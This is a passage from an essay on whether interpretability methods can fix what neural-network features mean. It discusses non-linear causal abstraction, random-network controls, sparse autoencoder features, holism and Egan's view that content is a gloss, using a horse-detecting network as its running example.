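These figures exaggerate the disagreement about content. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different places, but a network with spare neurons might run it in both. The networks were also tiny and trained on simple tasks. When the researchers trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A large model that has to use its neurons for many purposes may therefore have fewer possible explanations.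 However, the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

Still, missing data can't explain why two different algorithms both fitted the XOR network perfectly, since the researchers knew all of its weights. Either their criteria were too weak or nothing would have shown which algorithm was right. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion: an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. But they haven't shown that only one explanation would meet it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, we may just lack the right test for networks. But the analogy works only if there is a difference to detect, which Quine denied.

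### When every algorithm fits

Causal abstraction, the test in which a change to a network must have the effect that an algorithm predicts, requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is almost empty. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

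1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list, as we can with texts and digital pictures.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

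Under these assumptions, *any* algorithm for the task counts as one that the network implements, at least when the changes in the test come from running it on other inputs. Roughly, this is because the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can recover the input and work out what the algorithm would do with it. Since every output is reachable, the map can then turn the result into a state from which the network gives the required answer. The map therefore does the computation that we meant to attribute to the network.

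The assumptions don't always hold. For example, if a late layer kept only the tag "horse", pictures of different horses would produce the same activations there. The theorem also proves only that a suitable map exists, and finding it might require perfect knowledge of the network and every input.

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether such maps could be learned from examples. They gave Pythia language models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Using a flexible non-linear map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, which can't do the task. The match held on examples they had not used to fit the map, so it wasn't just memorisation. In a model with 410 million weights, a linear map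 came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

Not every attempt succeeded. On the task of comparing two pairs of items, one algorithm that starts by copying the first item stayed at about 50% even with the non-linear map. Further experiments suggested that the map wasn't powerful enough.

The theorem doesn't apply if we require the map to be linear, but then we need a reason to think that the network represents things linearly. One reason is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of activations, which makes information along a direction easy for it to use. But researchers have also found information that networks encode in other ways. Requiring linearity can also affect which label we choose. Of the probes for Othello-GPT, only the linear ones clearly favoured "mine" over "black". Sutter and colleagues conclude that we have no principled way to decide how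 complicated a map to allow.

Their results do suggest a useful comparison between trained and random networks. As training went on, simpler maps became good enough. If a label needs only a simple map in the trained network but a very complicated one in a random network, the label probably reflects something the network learned in training.

### Dead salmon and shuffled labels

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

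*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for a language model with random weights. Several components of its activity correlated with the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and a probe could predict whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove weak correlations like these, but not effects that are well above chance and no bigger than in a random network, as with the automatic labels that scored well on random transformers. The paper recommends running the same analysis on comparison networks, such as one with random weights throughout, one with a single block randomised, or one from partway through training.

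*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two controls for a claimed direction. Suppose a researcher says she has found a direction for horses. For the first control, she fits a direction the same way after shuffling the tags, so that "horse" no longer marks the horses. The second is a random direction that matches the overall pattern of variation in the layer's activity. If changing activity along her direction affects the output much more than changing it along either control, the effect probably has something to do with horses.

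These controls help a researcher avoid finding a horse feature where there isn't one. But a direction fitted to "horse or cow at night" would beat both controls too. She would have to compare the two directions on cases where the labels predict different results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise distinguishes noise from the problem that several explanations fit equally well. When the explanations fit the same record of activity, restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can help. The network may also have several pathways that could each produce the behaviour. Removing one may then change nothing because another compensates, so researchers need more targeted interventions.

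### Can we label features one at a time?

So far we have assumed that each feature could have a meaning of its own. According to the strong feature hypothesis, a network's computation consists entirely of interacting features, each feature is a direction in the network's activity, and we can state what each one means without mentioning the others. If this is right, a long enough catalogue of features would describe the whole network.

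There is good evidence that networks represent *some* things along single directions, but the strong hypothesis faces a regress. If we say that a network recognises Arabic because it has an "Arabic" feature, we still have to explain why that feature is active on Arabic and not on Persian, which uses nearly the same script. Eventually the explanation has to appeal to parts that help to recognise Arabic without representing anything like it.

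The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people and machines can know things tacitly, through what they are disposed to do, without explicitly representing them. A chess program might always move its knights correctly without containing any state that stands for the rule. Even an explicit feature may have no meaning outside the network. If a model counted how many times it had repeated a calculation, nothing in its input or output need correspond to that count.

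Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether the features that sparse autoencoders find could be the basic parts of word meanings, so that the meaning of "king" might consist of "masculine", "royal", "leader" and so on. The autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity by adding features together, but this doesn't by itself show that the features are parts of meanings. If you printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, you could rebuild the words from the columns, and nobody would think that the columns were parts of the words' meanings.

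Grindrod looks at the features that are active on "growing" when the narrator of *Moby-Dick* finds himself "growing grim about the mouth". One feature is for forms of "grow", one is for words ending in "-ing", and one has to do with the first person. The fourth has an automatic label about physical actions and states that involve force or effort, which hardly fits growing grim. Grindrod thinks the mistake is in the label rather than in the feature's activation. The feature's strongest examples include "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", so he takes it to respond to verbs that go with parts of the body, as "growing" does here with the mouth.

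The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. A small one might learn "circle", "square", "red", "blue" and "green", and use two features to represent a blue square. A larger one has room for a separate feature for every combination, so it can represent a blue square with one. The horse feature could split in the same way. Suppose a small autoencoder learns one feature that is active on horses and on cows at night, while a larger one learns "horse in daylight" and "large animal in the dark". The first feature's response to a cow at night might be an error, but "large animal in the dark" would be correctly active on the same photograph. The network is also the same in both cases, so whether we find an error seems to depend partly on the size of autoencoder the researcher chose.

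A defender of determinate content could reply that we should look at how the network's later layers use the activity, since that doesn't depend on any autoencoder. This is a good reply, but anyone who accepts it can no longer read the meaning from one autoencoder feature by itself.

Grindrod favours holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to each other. He includes features in this network of relations instead of treating them as its building blocks. Two models then treat a word or a feature alike to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both. Grindrod is writing about word meaning, but his idea also suggests a test for the horse feature. We could check whether its neighbours are "mare" and "saddle" or "dusk" and "silhouette". One drawback is that this makes retraining harder to describe. If we train the network on cows at night and the feature's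 neighbours change, we may have corrected a feature that always meant "horse" or given it a new content. Similarity comes in degrees, so there might be no sharp line between correcting the feature and changing its content.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, is more doubtful about the parts of a network. Physicists have modelled the flow of liquids using points on a grid and a few rules. The model represents the overall pattern of flow, but it is a mistake to ask what the connections between the points stand for in the liquid. Duede argues that deep learning models are similar, and that we have no good general reason to think their individual units or layers represent individual aspects of the world. The interventions on Othello-GPT provide a good reason in one case, but they don't justify assuming the same of every feature.

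### Does an interpreter have to choose?

Many people would say that none of this matters if an explanation does what we want. The philosopher Frances Egan develops a version of this view in her later work. On her account, a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a system calculates and how. If we add that one of the system's states represents an edge or a horse, we give a *gloss*, which connects the calculation to what we want to explain. We may need another gloss if our purpose changes.

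Suppose a conservationist uses our network to count wild horses. She might gloss the feature as "horse" and treat its response to the cow at night as an error, because it makes her count wrong. An engineer who wants to warn drivers about animals on the road after dark might gloss the same feature as "large animal" and treat that response as a success. On Egan's view, they don't disagree about the network. If both glosses lead to the same predictions about what the feature will do, each person can use whichever is more convenient.

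Joshi and colleagues discuss a related proposal that researchers should choose test tasks relevant to their final goal and judge interpretability methods by their performance on those tasks. They object that success on a test is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test but fail elsewhere. They also suggest that different uses require different amounts of precision. We can detect a concept without knowing exactly which parts of the activity carry it, but to edit one piece of knowledge we need to separate it from its neighbours.

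The conservationist's labels do differ once she takes the camera somewhere new. Here are three accounts of the feature, all of which fit its activity on horses and on cows at night:

| Account | Donkey in the dark | Sharp infrared picture of a cow at night | Wooden horse at noon | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It means "horse" but makes mistakes when only an outline is visible | active | inactive | inactive | train on more dark photographs with correct tags |
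| It means "horse or cow at night" | inactive | active | inactive | change the label, or train for a task that separates the two |
| It means "horse-shaped outline" | active | inactive | active | change the label, and look for horses elsewhere in the network |

Choosing the wrong repair could waste a lot of work. Suppose the network originally learned to tag photographs "farm animal" or "no farm animal". Training it on another 10,000 photographs of cows at night with the same tags would not teach it to distinguish cows from horses, because "farm animal" is the right tag for both. The conservationist would need a new objective with separate tags for horses and cows. If the network had already been trained with separate tags and still made mistakes in the dark, more examples might be enough.

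This is a good reason to distinguish a mistake from a different concept, but it doesn't refute Egan. The table lists predictions about what the feature will do, and we can also predict how it will respond to each kind of training. So someone who cares only about prediction would also want to tell these accounts apart rather than regard them as equally good.

The two sides disagree only about labels that would lead to the same predictions for every photograph, every intervention and every course of training. Examples are "horse" and "undetached horse part", or "horse-shaped outline" and "horse, with a mistake whenever something else has the outline". The conservationist would collect the same photographs and run the same training whichever label in a pair she chose, and she would count the wooden horse as an error simply because she wants to count horses. Petersen asked whether the network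 is wrong by its own standard, and Egan would say that for these pairs there is nothing further to find out.
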